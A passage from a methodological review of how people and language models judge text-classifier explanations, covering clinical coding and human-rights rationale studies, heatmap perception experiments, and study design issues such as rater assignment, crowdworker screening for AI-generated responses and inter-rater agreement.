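CAML did better than the ordinary CNN, but simple word matching did as well as CAML. If the two columns count different snippets, CAML and word matching each have 68 acceptable ones. Word matching can't be faithful, because it never uses a classifier, yet the physician found its snippets as plausible as any other method's. Mullenbach and colleagues call the comparison "unfair" in word matching's favor, because they left out every code for which no words in the summary matched the description. About 12% of the codes in the test set have no such match.

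One of their examples shows why the judge needed medical knowledge. The code was for systolic heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. The physician marked the logistic regression's snippet, which mentions "pump systolic dysfunction", as highly informative. He rejected CAML's snippet about a leaking valve and the word-matching snippet, in which "systolic" refers to a normal blood pressure reading. A lay reader might accept both rejected snippets, because one describes a heart problem and the other contains the word "systolic".

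All four methods produced unbroken passages of the same length, so the differences come from the words they selected, not the layout. But CAML had two more highly informative snippets out of 100 than word matching, and another physician could easily have reversed that lead.

### Medical coders and lay annotators on the same snippets

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, gave the same snippets to people with and without professional training. The snippets came from hospital summaries in the same database and had the same format, four words with five on either side. One method used the attention weights of a transformer, the type of network BERT is, to choose the words. The other, called "imitation" in the table, trained a simple formula for each code to imitate a transformer's output and chose the words with the most weight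 in the formula.

The annotators judged both methods on 3,813 codes that both models had predicted, so the explanations they compared were always for the same prediction. Two lay annotators worked full-time for two weeks, and six certified medical coders worked part-time for three weeks. They rated each snippet highly informative, informative or irrelevant, without knowing which method had produced it.

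| Judges and method | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Share not irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators, attention | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.75% |
| Lay annotators, imitation | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.25% |
| Medical coders, attention | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.34% |
| Medical coders, imitation | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.36% |

Lay annotators and medical coders both preferred attention, by 22.5 and 53 percentage points respectively. The coders judged fewer of either method's explanations useful. Their share was 48 points lower than the lay annotators' for the imitation method and 17 points lower for attention. Using only lay annotators would have led to the conclusion that the imitation method usually gives a useful explanation, whereas the coders found that it does so less than one time in ten.

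Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the lay annotators' lack of medical knowledge, which made them generous. The instructions may have encouraged this by counting a snippet as informative if it was merely related to the code's description. In one published example, the code is for tooth decay and both snippets contain "dental extractions". But the four words at the centre of one snippet are "and right heart catheterization", and those at the centre of the other name abdominal surgery. Teeth are mentioned only in the context that the researchers added, so an annotator who accepted either snippet would be crediting the method for words it hadn't ranked highest.

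The instructions also suited the attention method. Its model uses each code's description to direct attention to similar text, and the annotators rated text partly on how closely it resembled the description.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement between the groups by dividing the number of snippets that both put in a category by the number that at least one put there. For "highly informative", the overlap was 39.2% with attention and 7.0% with the imitation method. The second figure had to be low because the coders chose only 145 of the imitation method's snippets and the lay annotators chose 865. Even if the lay annotators had chosen all 145, the overlap would have been only 17%. For "informative", the overlaps were 18.5% and 5.0%, about what one would expect if each group had assigned its ratings at random, so the two groups evidently understood this middle category differently.

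The groups differed in more than training, however. There were only two lay annotators, so one lenient annotator could have raised their figures considerably, and Kim and colleagues don't report how far members of the same group agreed. No one rated random passages either, so it is unclear how many favourable ratings the lay annotators would have given to random fourteen-word passages from hospital records.

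### A larger panel of clinicians

Some expert studies recruit more than a handful of judges. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, recruited 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, through the freelance platform Upwork. The classifier, a medical version of BERT, predicted from admission notes whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The clinicians compared LIME highlights, attention highlights, records of similar patients, and reasons written by GPT-4.

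Fifteen clinicians preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Some objected to highlights on words such as "of" and "with", although the researchers had checked the examples for obviously irrelevant content.

Attention did well in the two studies of medical codes, where it selected one passage per code. Hou and Wang instead highlighted the 30% of words with the highest attention in a model that computes no separate weights for each label. The clinicians may have rejected the scattered highlighting, this way of computing attention, or both. The study also had more judges but fewer texts. Each clinician saw only one example of each method, so the results are better evidence of how clinicians' opinions vary than of how the methods perform on other patients.

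### Lawyers and human rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated a person's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the Court had found a violation. They then compared two extraction methods:

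- **MaRC** gradually adjusts a mask over the text. It looks for a short selection, preferably in connected passages, that is enough for the classifier's prediction and without which the prediction fails.
- **ISR** tries out several sources of saliency scores, including attention, integrated gradients and LIME, and several rationale lengths. For each text, it keeps the combination that changes the classifier's output most when the selected words are masked. Namazov and colleagues modified it to select several unbroken passages of at least five tokens each.

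Existing research offered little guidance on how to judge a legal rationale, so four legal experts wrote their own rules. They labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements, and revised the rules. They repeated this in three more rounds of four, two and three decisions, for a total of twelve. Among other things, they had to decide what it means for a passage to "support" a conclusion.

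The main experiment used ten other cases in which the Court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts of each case, knowing which right was at issue and that the Court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported this outcome. Expert B then judged three rationales for each case, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR. Expert B saw only the selected passages and said whether, taken together, they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one occurred.

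These arrangements dealt with some of the causes of disagreement between experts, since both experts were unfamiliar with the cases and Expert A didn't have to predict the outcome. But only one person gave the final verdicts. Expert B could probably also tell which rationales were human, because the published examples of machine rationales are entirely in lower case, with placeholders for apostrophes and quotation marks.

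Nine of ISR's ten rationales and seven of MaRC's were neither supportive nor sufficient. The table shows these results alongside scores from two word-deletion tests of faithfulness, adjusted so that higher is better on both.

| | Random | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized sufficiency | .25 | .28 | .61 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | .45 | .62 | .78 |
| Rationales that failed both of Expert B's questions | – | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

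MaRC scored best of all the methods tested, including the individual sources of scores that ISR combines. This is not surprising, because MaRC searches directly for words that do well on both tests, and its scores show that the search succeeded. The lawyer's verdicts show that words the classifier's output depends on may still make a poor legal argument.

Namazov and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases may seem few, but say the expert work cost thousands of euros, which ruled out a larger sample. The results are enough to show that these rationales often fail, but not to rank the two methods. With seven failures in ten, MaRC's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a difference of two cases between the methods could easily be chance. These calculations also rely on Expert B's judgment, and a more lenient lawyer might have passed more of the rationales.

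### Language models as legal judges

To test whether language models could serve as cheaper judges, Namazov and colleagues gave the 30 rationales to open-weight models and asked them Expert B's two questions. The models were Llama 3.1 (70B), Mixtral and Gemma 2, all released in 2023 or 2024. In some runs, the researchers also gave the models Expert B's answers for the other four cases about the same right.

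The best agreement with Expert B was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The data are therefore consistent with anything from near-chance agreement to agreement high enough for a fairly reliable substitute. Smaller models in an earlier version of the study reached at most 0.29, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.57.

Kappa is more informative here than the share of matching answers. Expert B judged at least 16 of the 20 machine rationales insufficient, so a judge that always answered "insufficient" would match Expert B on at least 80% of them but have a kappa of zero.

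Agreement among the models did not predict their agreement with the lawyer. In one setting, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, more than twice the highest kappa between any model and Expert B. On support, Mixtral and Llama hardly agreed, with values from 0.04 to 0.10.

A model can reach the same verdict as an expert for a different reason. For ISR's rationale in *Malayevy v. Russia*, every model agreed with Expert B that the passages did not support a violation. Expert B dismissed them as "random words". In one run, Gemma interpreted the same passages as being about a property dispute and an eviction, and answered no because it found no interference with private or family life.

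### Bad choices or broken sentences

The experts mainly complained that they could not understand the rationales. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or strings of numbers from dates and references. Others broke off just before an important fact. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a father wanted his children returned from Hungary to Spain. One of ISR's passages says that the constitutional court suspended the return proceedings, then ends at the word "cancelled", partway through describing what the court did in February 2020. The next words explain that the court cancelled the last procedure partly because nobody had sufficiently evaluated the psychological effect on the children. ISR had found a relevant part of the text, but a lawyer who saw only that passage could not have known why it was relevant.

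Expert A instead selected whole paragraphs, or long unbroken parts of them, and kept the events in order. Expert B's verdicts may therefore partly reflect the same preference for continuous text that crowdworkers showed. Expert B asked for "normal" rationales before deciding anything about *Malayevy*, which is a complaint about the rationales' form.

Form doesn't fully explain these failures, though. Across the ten cases, MaRC selected 5,183 tokens and Expert A only 3,959, so MaRC's rationales did not fail because they were too short. In an earlier round on five cases, experts also judged each passage separately. They could use the case as background and look up a missing subject or who a pronoun referred to, and a passage only had to give some support for the outcome. Even so, they accepted only 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170. This is the best evidence that the methods often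 chose the wrong content.

That evidence is also ambiguous. The experts could reject a passage because it was irrelevant, was relevant but gave no support, favoured the opposite outcome, or was incomplete or contradictory, and the published totals combine all of these reasons. Namazov and colleagues dropped the test from the main study because single passages conveyed so little, whereas a set of them could still be informative. For example, a case about excessive delay may depend on a dozen dates, none of which shows a violation on its own.

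The medical studies show that experts don't reject extracts just because they are short. Medical coders accepted 62% of the fourteen-word snippets that attention selected and 9% of those from the imitation method. Both kinds had the same format, so the difference must come from the content. However, a diagnosis can depend on a single phrase, while a human rights violation usually depends on a sequence of events.

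In the legal study, much of the rejection under Expert B's two questions probably came from the text being broken into fragments, and an unknown share of the rest came from poor selection. Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of lawyers. The verdicts support the narrower conclusion that lawyers can't use what these two methods extracted. A better test would extend each machine-selected passage to the full paragraph, cut Expert A's paragraphs into fragments the same length as the original machine selections, and have several lawyers judge all four versions. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) already extracted rationales by paragraph for cases from the same court in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*.

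## Experiments on how readers perceive highlighting

If a heatmap shades "superb" and "but" in the same red, the two words have the same saliency score, and readers should conclude that both mattered equally to the model. Researchers have tested this by holding the score fixed, varying the word or the display, and asking readers how important the word seems. These experiments help show how much of a preference for one extraction method could come from the display, but they can't show which method people prefer because they don't compare methods.

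### Rating one word at a time

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences from online reviews, such as "Best Electrician in Florence". Each word had a red background, with a stronger red for a higher saliency score. The workers understood that a model was classifying the sentiment of the sentences. They rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one randomly chosen word or punctuation mark in each sentence had been to the model.

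The scores were random numbers, and each worker saw a different set. A real extraction method might give emotional words high scores, making it impossible to tell whether readers were responding to the colour or to the word. With random scores, "amazing" is as likely to be dark red as a full stop is. If "amazing" still gets higher ratings than a full stop of the same shade, the difference must come from the readers or the display.

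Schuff and colleagues analysed the ratings with a statistical model that places the perceived importance of a word on a continuous hidden scale:

importance = f₁(saliency) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + differences between workers and between sentences

Each f is a curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The full model also lets pairs of factors interact. Six thresholds, at −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22, divide the hidden scale into the seven ratings. Moving a word up this scale by about two units therefore raises its rating by about one point.

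Colour had by far the strongest effect, so workers mostly understood the heatmap. But five other factors also had significant effects:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise may be due to the size of the coloured box, which is as wide as the word. The fall is harder to explain.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a longer sentence contains more shades, which makes people reluctant to give any one of them the top rating.
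- **Rank in the sentence.** A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in its sentence were darker. One worker gave a pale "Best" a 2 because the other words had deeper shades.
- **Position in the session.** Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences and showed no sign of levelling off.
- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than mild ones. This looks like belief bias, with workers partly rating what would have mattered to them. One worker gave the red full stop in "Room was amazing." a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important.

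A word's frequency in English, its position in the sentence, its capitalization and its grammatical role had no significant effect.

These effects are small. The plots that Schuff (2024) reprints in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing* show ratings rising by about ten units, or five points, between the palest and the strongest red. The axes for the other five factors cover only about 0.8 units each, so none of them moves a rating by much more than 0.4 points, about the same as changing the colour by 8% of its full range. But several factors can act on the same word, so readers could rate a short word in a long sentence near the start of a session a full point lower than an eight-letter word of the same colour in a short sentence near the end.

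Not all of these effects are mistakes. A given shade of red has no correct rating, and many extraction methods produce scores that are meaningful only relative to the other words in the text, so a reader who pays attention to rank may be using the heatmap sensibly. But word length and position in the session should not affect ratings, because neither is related to what a heatmap is supposed to communicate.

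### Which effects recur

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. In another experiment, 60 English-speaking workers rated words in new review sentences. This time the researchers used real scores, computed with integrated gradients for a sentiment classifier. Each worker saw 150 sentences, 50 as ordinary heatmaps and 100 in two alternative displays.

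In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 150 English sentences from Wikipedia, again with a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 workers who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a version of the language model BART. The table shows which factors had a significant effect in each experiment, for ordinary heatmaps only.

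| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (colour) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Position in session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rank in sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
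| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | – | – |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position in sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Capitalization | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | unclear |

Apart from colour, only word length was significant in all five experiments. Position in the session was significant in four. The effect of sentiment, the clearest sign of belief bias, was significant in one experiment and narrowly missed significance in the integrated gradients experiment (p = 0.06). The latter had only 3,000 ratings of ordinary heatmaps, compared with 7,442 analysed ratings in the first experiment, so it was more likely to miss a small effect.

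Some of the less consistent effects were large. In the German experiment, words entirely in capitals scored 1.91 units higher than lower-case words, which is more than a full rating point, but this estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.96). Numbers scored 1.39 units higher than punctuation marks, which is close to a full rating point, and this estimate is more precise (standard error 0.36). Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers consider numbers important for checking facts. If so, the task in which a heatmap appears affects which words seem important.

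Jacovi and colleagues report reproducing the effects of word length, position in the session, capitalization and grammatical role with both kinds of score, but their published statistics don't fully support this. With SHAP scores, the p-value for capitalization is 0.71. The entry for grammatical role looks like a misprint, because its values resemble those for differences between workers.

### When neighbouring words matter

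The Wikipedia experiments mainly tested whether the shade of one word changes how important a neighboring word seems. In "headquartered in New York since", a reader might rate "York" as more important if "New" is dark red, because the two words form a name. Jacovi and colleagues call this assimilation. A dark "since" might instead make "York" look pale and unimportant, which they call contrast.

To separate these cases, they classified each pair of neighbouring words as a fixed phrase, such as "ice hockey" or "Air Force", or not. A fixed phrase had to be a grammatical unit in the sentence, and its words had to occur together unusually often in a large collection of Wikipedia sentences. They then added four curved surfaces to the statistical model, one each for left and right neighbours inside and outside a fixed phrase. Each surface shows how a word's rating depends on its own saliency score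 and on the difference between that score and its neighbour's.

| Neighbour | Random scores: effect | p-value | Range on the hidden scale | SHAP: effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, no fixed phrase | contrast | 0.002 | 0.6 | none found | 0.37 |
| Left, fixed phrase | assimilation at medium shades | 0.038 | 1.0 | none found | 0.49 |
| Right, no fixed phrase | contrast | 0.049 | 0.3 | none found | 0.06 |
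| Right, fixed phrase | none found | 0.58 | 0.0 | assimilation for pale words, contrast at medium shades | 0.01 |

The ranges are differences between the highest and lowest contour lines in the plots that Schuff reprints. If a rating point covers about two units, as in the first experiment, a neighbouring word could change a rating by at most about half a point, and only with an extreme combination of shades. Part of the range may also come from the rated word's own shade, so a neighbour's typical effect is probably much smaller.

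With random scores, neighbouring words usually pushed a word's rating away from their own shade, a contrast effect. In fixed phrases, however, the first word pulled the rating of the second towards its own shade. Jacovi and colleagues relate this to psychological research finding that people who attend to a whole tend to assimilate its parts, while people who attend to details tend to contrast them. A reader may see "New York" as a single item but "York since" as two words.

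None of the three effects found with random scores was significant with SHAP scores. The only significant SHAP effect was in the remaining position, where random scores had shown none. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. The SHAP experiment also had fewer workers. Two of the three effects with random scores were only just significant, and the researchers tested four kinds of neighbour, so one of these effects may have been due to chance. They got similar results with other definitions of a fixed phrase, but those analyses used the same ratings.

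Readers probably take neighbouring words into account. It is much less certain which neighbours matter and in which direction, so researchers can't yet predict the effect on a particular heatmap.

### Bars and recoloured heatmaps

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to remove the unwanted effects. One replaced the colours with a bar chart that gives each word a bar of the same width in an area separate from the text, so a long word takes up no more of the display than a short one. Unlike a heatmap, the chart also shows where 0 and 1 lie.

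The other was to change the colours in advance. The statistical model from the first experiment predicts how important a word will seem given its shade, length, sentence and other properties. It can also predict how important the same shade would seem on a reference word chosen to be as neutral as possible. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated bias:

bias = predicted importance of this word − predicted importance of the reference word at the original shade

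The program makes a word slightly paler if its bias is positive and slightly darker if its bias is negative. Changing one word can alter the ranks of all the others, so the program goes through the sentence repeatedly, making smaller changes each time. In "many thanks 2scompany …", for instance, it lightened "thanks" and darkened the rest. The model predicted that adjusting the shades removed 94.9% of the bias in "Great people!" and 76.3% in the one-word review "Rubbish", but these predictions don't show how readers responded.

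The 60 workers in the integrated-gradients experiment rated words in all three displays. The table shows p-values for the factors other than saliency. A value below 0.05 means the factor still affected ratings.

| Factor | Ordinary heatmap | Bars | Recoloured heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | <0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Position in session | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Rank in sentence | 0.0002 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
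| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.90 | <0.0001 |
| Sentiment | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Word frequency | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Position in sentence | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Capitalization | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Bar charts removed the effect of word length, as Schuff and colleagues had predicted, and the fitted curve was almost flat. But workers still compared words within a sentence, even though the chart's fixed top and bottom should have made this less necessary.

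Schuff and colleagues count recolouring as a success for position in the session because the fitted curve became flat. However, position had no significant effect with the ordinary heatmap in this experiment either, so there was little to correct. Recolouring left an effect of word length that they describe as different but equally distorting. Sentence length, sentiment and capitalization also had significant effects with recolouring but not with the ordinary heatmap, so on this evidence recolouring did more harm than good.

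One possible reason is the choice of reference word. It was about 25 characters long, but Schuff and colleagues had excluded ratings of words with 20 or more characters before fitting the model, so the corrections relied on predictions for a word longer than any in the model's data. Recolouring also raised ratings overall by 1.11 units, or most of a rating point, while bars lowered them by 0.60 units. Average ratings from studies with different displays are therefore not directly comparable.

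Users may also dislike bars. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study. The experts saw attention weights from the language model XLNet as background colour, text brightness or a horizontal bar under each word. After each abstract, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words had been.

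For systematic reviews, which summarize all the research on a question, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75 on a five-point scale. Bars had the lowest averages for all four types of study reported, from 1.57 to 1.75. Every display used attention weights from the same model, so the display alone may account for the 0.8-point difference in the ratings for systematic reviews. With only five raters, though, one or two experts who disliked bars could have produced much of the gap. The experts also rated helpfulness rather than the importance of single words, and a display that is tiring to read can still communicate scores accurately.

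### Whether the layout changes opinions about the text

An explanation might also affect what people think of the text itself. *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024) tested this with 114 participants on Prolific. Each participant rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with the classification of 20 sentences, ten for racism and ten for misogyny. They rated every sentence first without an explanation and then with one.

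Participants were in three groups of 38, and each group saw a different layout based on integrated gradients:

- The sentence, with green for words that supported the classification and red for words that counted against it.
- A list of the words that contributed most to the classification across the whole training set.
- The highlighted sentence followed by the list.

None of the layouts had a significant effect on the ratings. The estimated change was −0.22 for highlighting (p = 0.72) and −0.02 for each of the other two layouts (p = 0.98). The groups did not differ significantly from each other either. Ratings depended mainly on the sentence and the person judging it.

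Freitas dos Santos and colleagues think that participants already had firm views on hate speech, or that the highlighted words matched the ones participants would have picked. One participant said the scores mostly confirmed their own opinion. The order of the questions may have contributed, because people may not want to contradict an answer they have just given.

The study could easily have missed a modest effect. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The estimate for highlighting is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.63, so the data are compatible with a shift of about one unit in either direction. The analysis also seems to have lost most of the benefit of asking the same person about each sentence twice. It has 38 degrees of freedom for sentences, which implies 40 different sentences rather than 20,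 so the researchers apparently modeled a sentence with and without an explanation as two unrelated texts.

This null result doesn't contradict the effects of word length or position in the session. In those experiments, workers judged what had mattered to a model, which they could only infer from the display. Here, participants judged the sentence itself and could ignore the display. People who judge whether a rationale supports a label may also be able to ignore the display when they can see the whole text.

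### Equal scores, different impressions

None of these experiments ranked extraction methods, so how their results affect such rankings has to be inferred. Suppose two methods explain why a classifier labelled this part of the film review positive: "both leads are superb and the ending moved me to tears". Both methods give "superb" and "moved" a score of 0.6. Method A gives every other word zero, while method B also gives "and" and "ending" 0.8.

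| | superb | and | ending | moved | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

A reader could reasonably prefer method A because "and" is a poor reason for a positive label. But the display may also change how the reader sees "superb" and "moved", the two words on which the methods agree. They are the darkest words in method A's heatmap, but in method B's they rank below two darker words, and each stands beside one of them. If the rank and contrast effects found with random scores apply here, both words will seem less important in method B's heatmap, although their scores and colours are the same in both. In method B's heatmap, "ending" may also seem more important than "and" because its coloured box is twice as wide.

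Ratings of individual words probably shift by a few tenths of a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody has measured how such shifts affect a rating of the whole rationale. They are unlikely to reverse a large difference between two methods, but they could matter when the methods' ratings are close.

A display effect favours neither method if it applies equally to both, so word length can distort a comparison only if one method tends to mark longer words than the other. The two models that Mohankumar and colleagues compared probably differed in this way, since the ordinary LSTM gave far more attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews than the Diversity LSTM did. Because a punctuation mark is only one character wide, annotators may have underestimated how much attention the ordinary LSTM wasted on punctuation. If so, the display made the ordinary LSTM look better than it was, and the Diversity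 LSTM won despite this disadvantage.

Researchers could check for such effects by showing each method's scores both as a heatmap and as bars. If one method wins only with the heatmap, its lead probably depends on the display. Studies that highlight every selected word in the same colour would need a different check, because all the experiments on single words used graded scores. Uniform highlighting removes differences in shade between selected words, but longer words still have a larger coloured area.

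## Recruitment, sampling and statistical comparison

When two extraction methods score almost the same, their order may depend on which texts the researchers sampled or who rated the rationales. Researchers can prevent some of these effects when they plan a study and estimate others when they analyse it. Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, recommend deciding whom an explanation is for and what purpose it should serve, then choosing the task, criteria and participants to fit.

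### Choosing the texts

Every method should explain the same classifier's predictions on the same texts, or one method may score higher because its examples were easier. A random sample shows how the methods perform in ordinary use, but it usually contains too few of the classifier's errors to compare the methods on those errors.

Researchers can instead sample right and wrong predictions separately and report the results for each. In Nguyen's 2018 study, the share of wrong predictions affected the average result. On newsgroup posts, ten gradient highlights beat ten random ones by 11 percentage points where the network was right and by 26 where it was wrong. The network was wrong on about 31% of the sampled posts, so the average advantage was about 16 points. In ordinary use, it would be wrong on only 6% of posts, and the advantage would be about 12 points.

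Researchers should also balance the labels, since nearly all of LimitedInk's advantage over random excerpts came from negative reviews. They should avoid removing texts because a rationale looks bad. Hou and Wang checked their examples for obviously irrelevant highlights before showing them to clinicians, and this kind of check inflates the ratings of whichever method fails most often.

### Assigning methods to raters

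Some raters are more lenient than others, so each should judge every method, but preferably on different texts, so that nobody remembers one rationale while judging another from the same text. A rotation called a Latin square achieves this:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater group 1 | attention | gradients | LIME |
| Rater group 2 | gradients | LIME | attention |
| Rater group 3 | LIME | attention | gradients |

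Each group of raters sees all three methods but no text twice, and every text appears once with each method. This rotation matters most when raters see only the rationale, because raters who see the whole text can judge rationales from several methods for the same text.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, compared five sources of news summaries. They divided 100 documents into 20 blocks of five, so each block had 25 summaries. Three people judged the summaries in each block in random order, and nobody judged more than one block. The 60 raters produced 1,500 judgments. Three people reading everything would have produced the same number, but the results would have depended on the tastes of those three.

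Random order matters because ratings can drift. In the heatmap experiments by Schuff and colleagues, ratings rose gradually over 150 sentences, so a method that always came last would have received higher ratings because of its position. Raters also should not know which method they are judging, and hiding its name may not be enough. Namazov and colleagues' machine rationales were all in lower case, which probably showed raters which ones they were. Giving every rationale the same capitals, punctuation and spacing removes that clue.

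Published papers often omit details of their study design. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summaries from 2017 to 2019, and only 6 of the 49 that used crowdworkers reported the full design.

### Recruitment and screening

Many of the studies described so far recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Anyone repeating these studies needs a different pool of workers, so a new ranking could reflect the change of workers as well as any change of model.

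Researchers usually filter workers by country, language and approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters accepted. A high approval rate does not guarantee that a person is doing the work. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and required an approval rate above 98% on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted text for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk.

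Neither percentage is precise. The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true share could be from about 3% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may include people who reported using AI only because they clicked at random. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used it.

Larger samples also suggest that the problem on Prolific is real but limited. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot with a much higher figure, 45%, but this includes everyone who tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, which people also do for other reasons.

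AI agents that complete a whole survey are a separate problem. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on agents, on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on participants from seven online platforms. The five best tests flagged 6% of participants on Prolific, 41% of those on Mechanical Turk (recruited through the company CloudResearch), and 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. Zhang and colleagues warn that the tests may miss people who only get help from a language model.

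None of these surveys involved rationales, but the likely effect on a rationale study can be estimated. Suppose readers get 80% of labels right with method A and 70% with method B, while a language model gets 95% right with either. If models supply 8% of the answers, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.2, and researchers need roughly 13% more answers to detect it. If models supply 84%, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and researchers need about 16 times as many answers. The ranking of the methods could also change if models are better than people at inferring labels from scattered words.

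Conventional attention checks do little to keep AI agents out of a study, because language models can follow an instruction such as "select disagree". None of Zhang and colleagues' five best tests was of this kind. The best one looked for unnatural typing and caught every commercial agent given only simple instructions. Other effective tests used questions that AI can answer but most people can't, and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Some of the tests they rejected wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people tested in person, so researchers who relied on them would have discarded many genuine participants.

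Most rationale studies collect only clicks, which leaves no typing to examine. Adding an open question, such as how the participant decided on the last answer, would provide some. Xu and Malkin's results also bear on several other precautions:

- **Comprehension questions** still help. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered one correctly, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.
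- **Speed limits** would probably miss them. Suspected users took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372, although this difference was not statistically significant.
- **A request not to use AI** may work. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received one were flagged, but the drop from 8% could be chance.
- **Blocking copy and paste** can backfire. On Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

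Researchers should write down their rules for excluding participants before they see the results for each method. They also need money to replace the participants they exclude. Prolific's guide *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* allows researchers to use the techniques it describes to decide whom to exclude from the analysis, but not as the sole grounds for rejecting a submission.

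Pay should be based on how long the task takes in a pilot. Jain and colleagues paid $0.24 per rationale, based on a median pilot time of two minutes, which comes to $7.20 an hour. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) reports paying $15 an hour for judgments of word lists, and Xu and Malkin paid the same rate. Neither study varied the pay, so neither shows how much it affects quality.

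### Agreement between raters

The formula for Cohen's kappa shows how it corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Jain and colleagues report agreement of just over 84% on film reviews. If each rater calls half the reviews positive, they will both say "positive" by chance a quarter of the time and both say "negative" another quarter, so pₑ is 0.5 and κ = (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68.

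The same 84% agreement can be barely better than chance when one label dominates. If both raters call 90% of the reviews positive, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.11. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it allows for missing judgments and for ordered scales, where it counts a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

A study can compare methods reliably even when its raters disagree about single texts. Steen and Markert had raters score the coherence of summaries from 1 to 7, and alpha was only 0.22. Steen and Markert then split the judgments into halves that shared neither raters nor documents, and correlated the systems' average scores between the halves. The average correlation over 1,000 random splits was 0.96, so individual quirks had largely cancelled out.

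Even when ratings and rankings correlate highly, they may not show which of two closely matched sets of summaries is better. Human-written summaries were rated slightly higher for coherence than one system's summaries (4.33 against 4.17), but other raters, who ranked the summaries, placed that system slightly ahead. Neither difference was significant.

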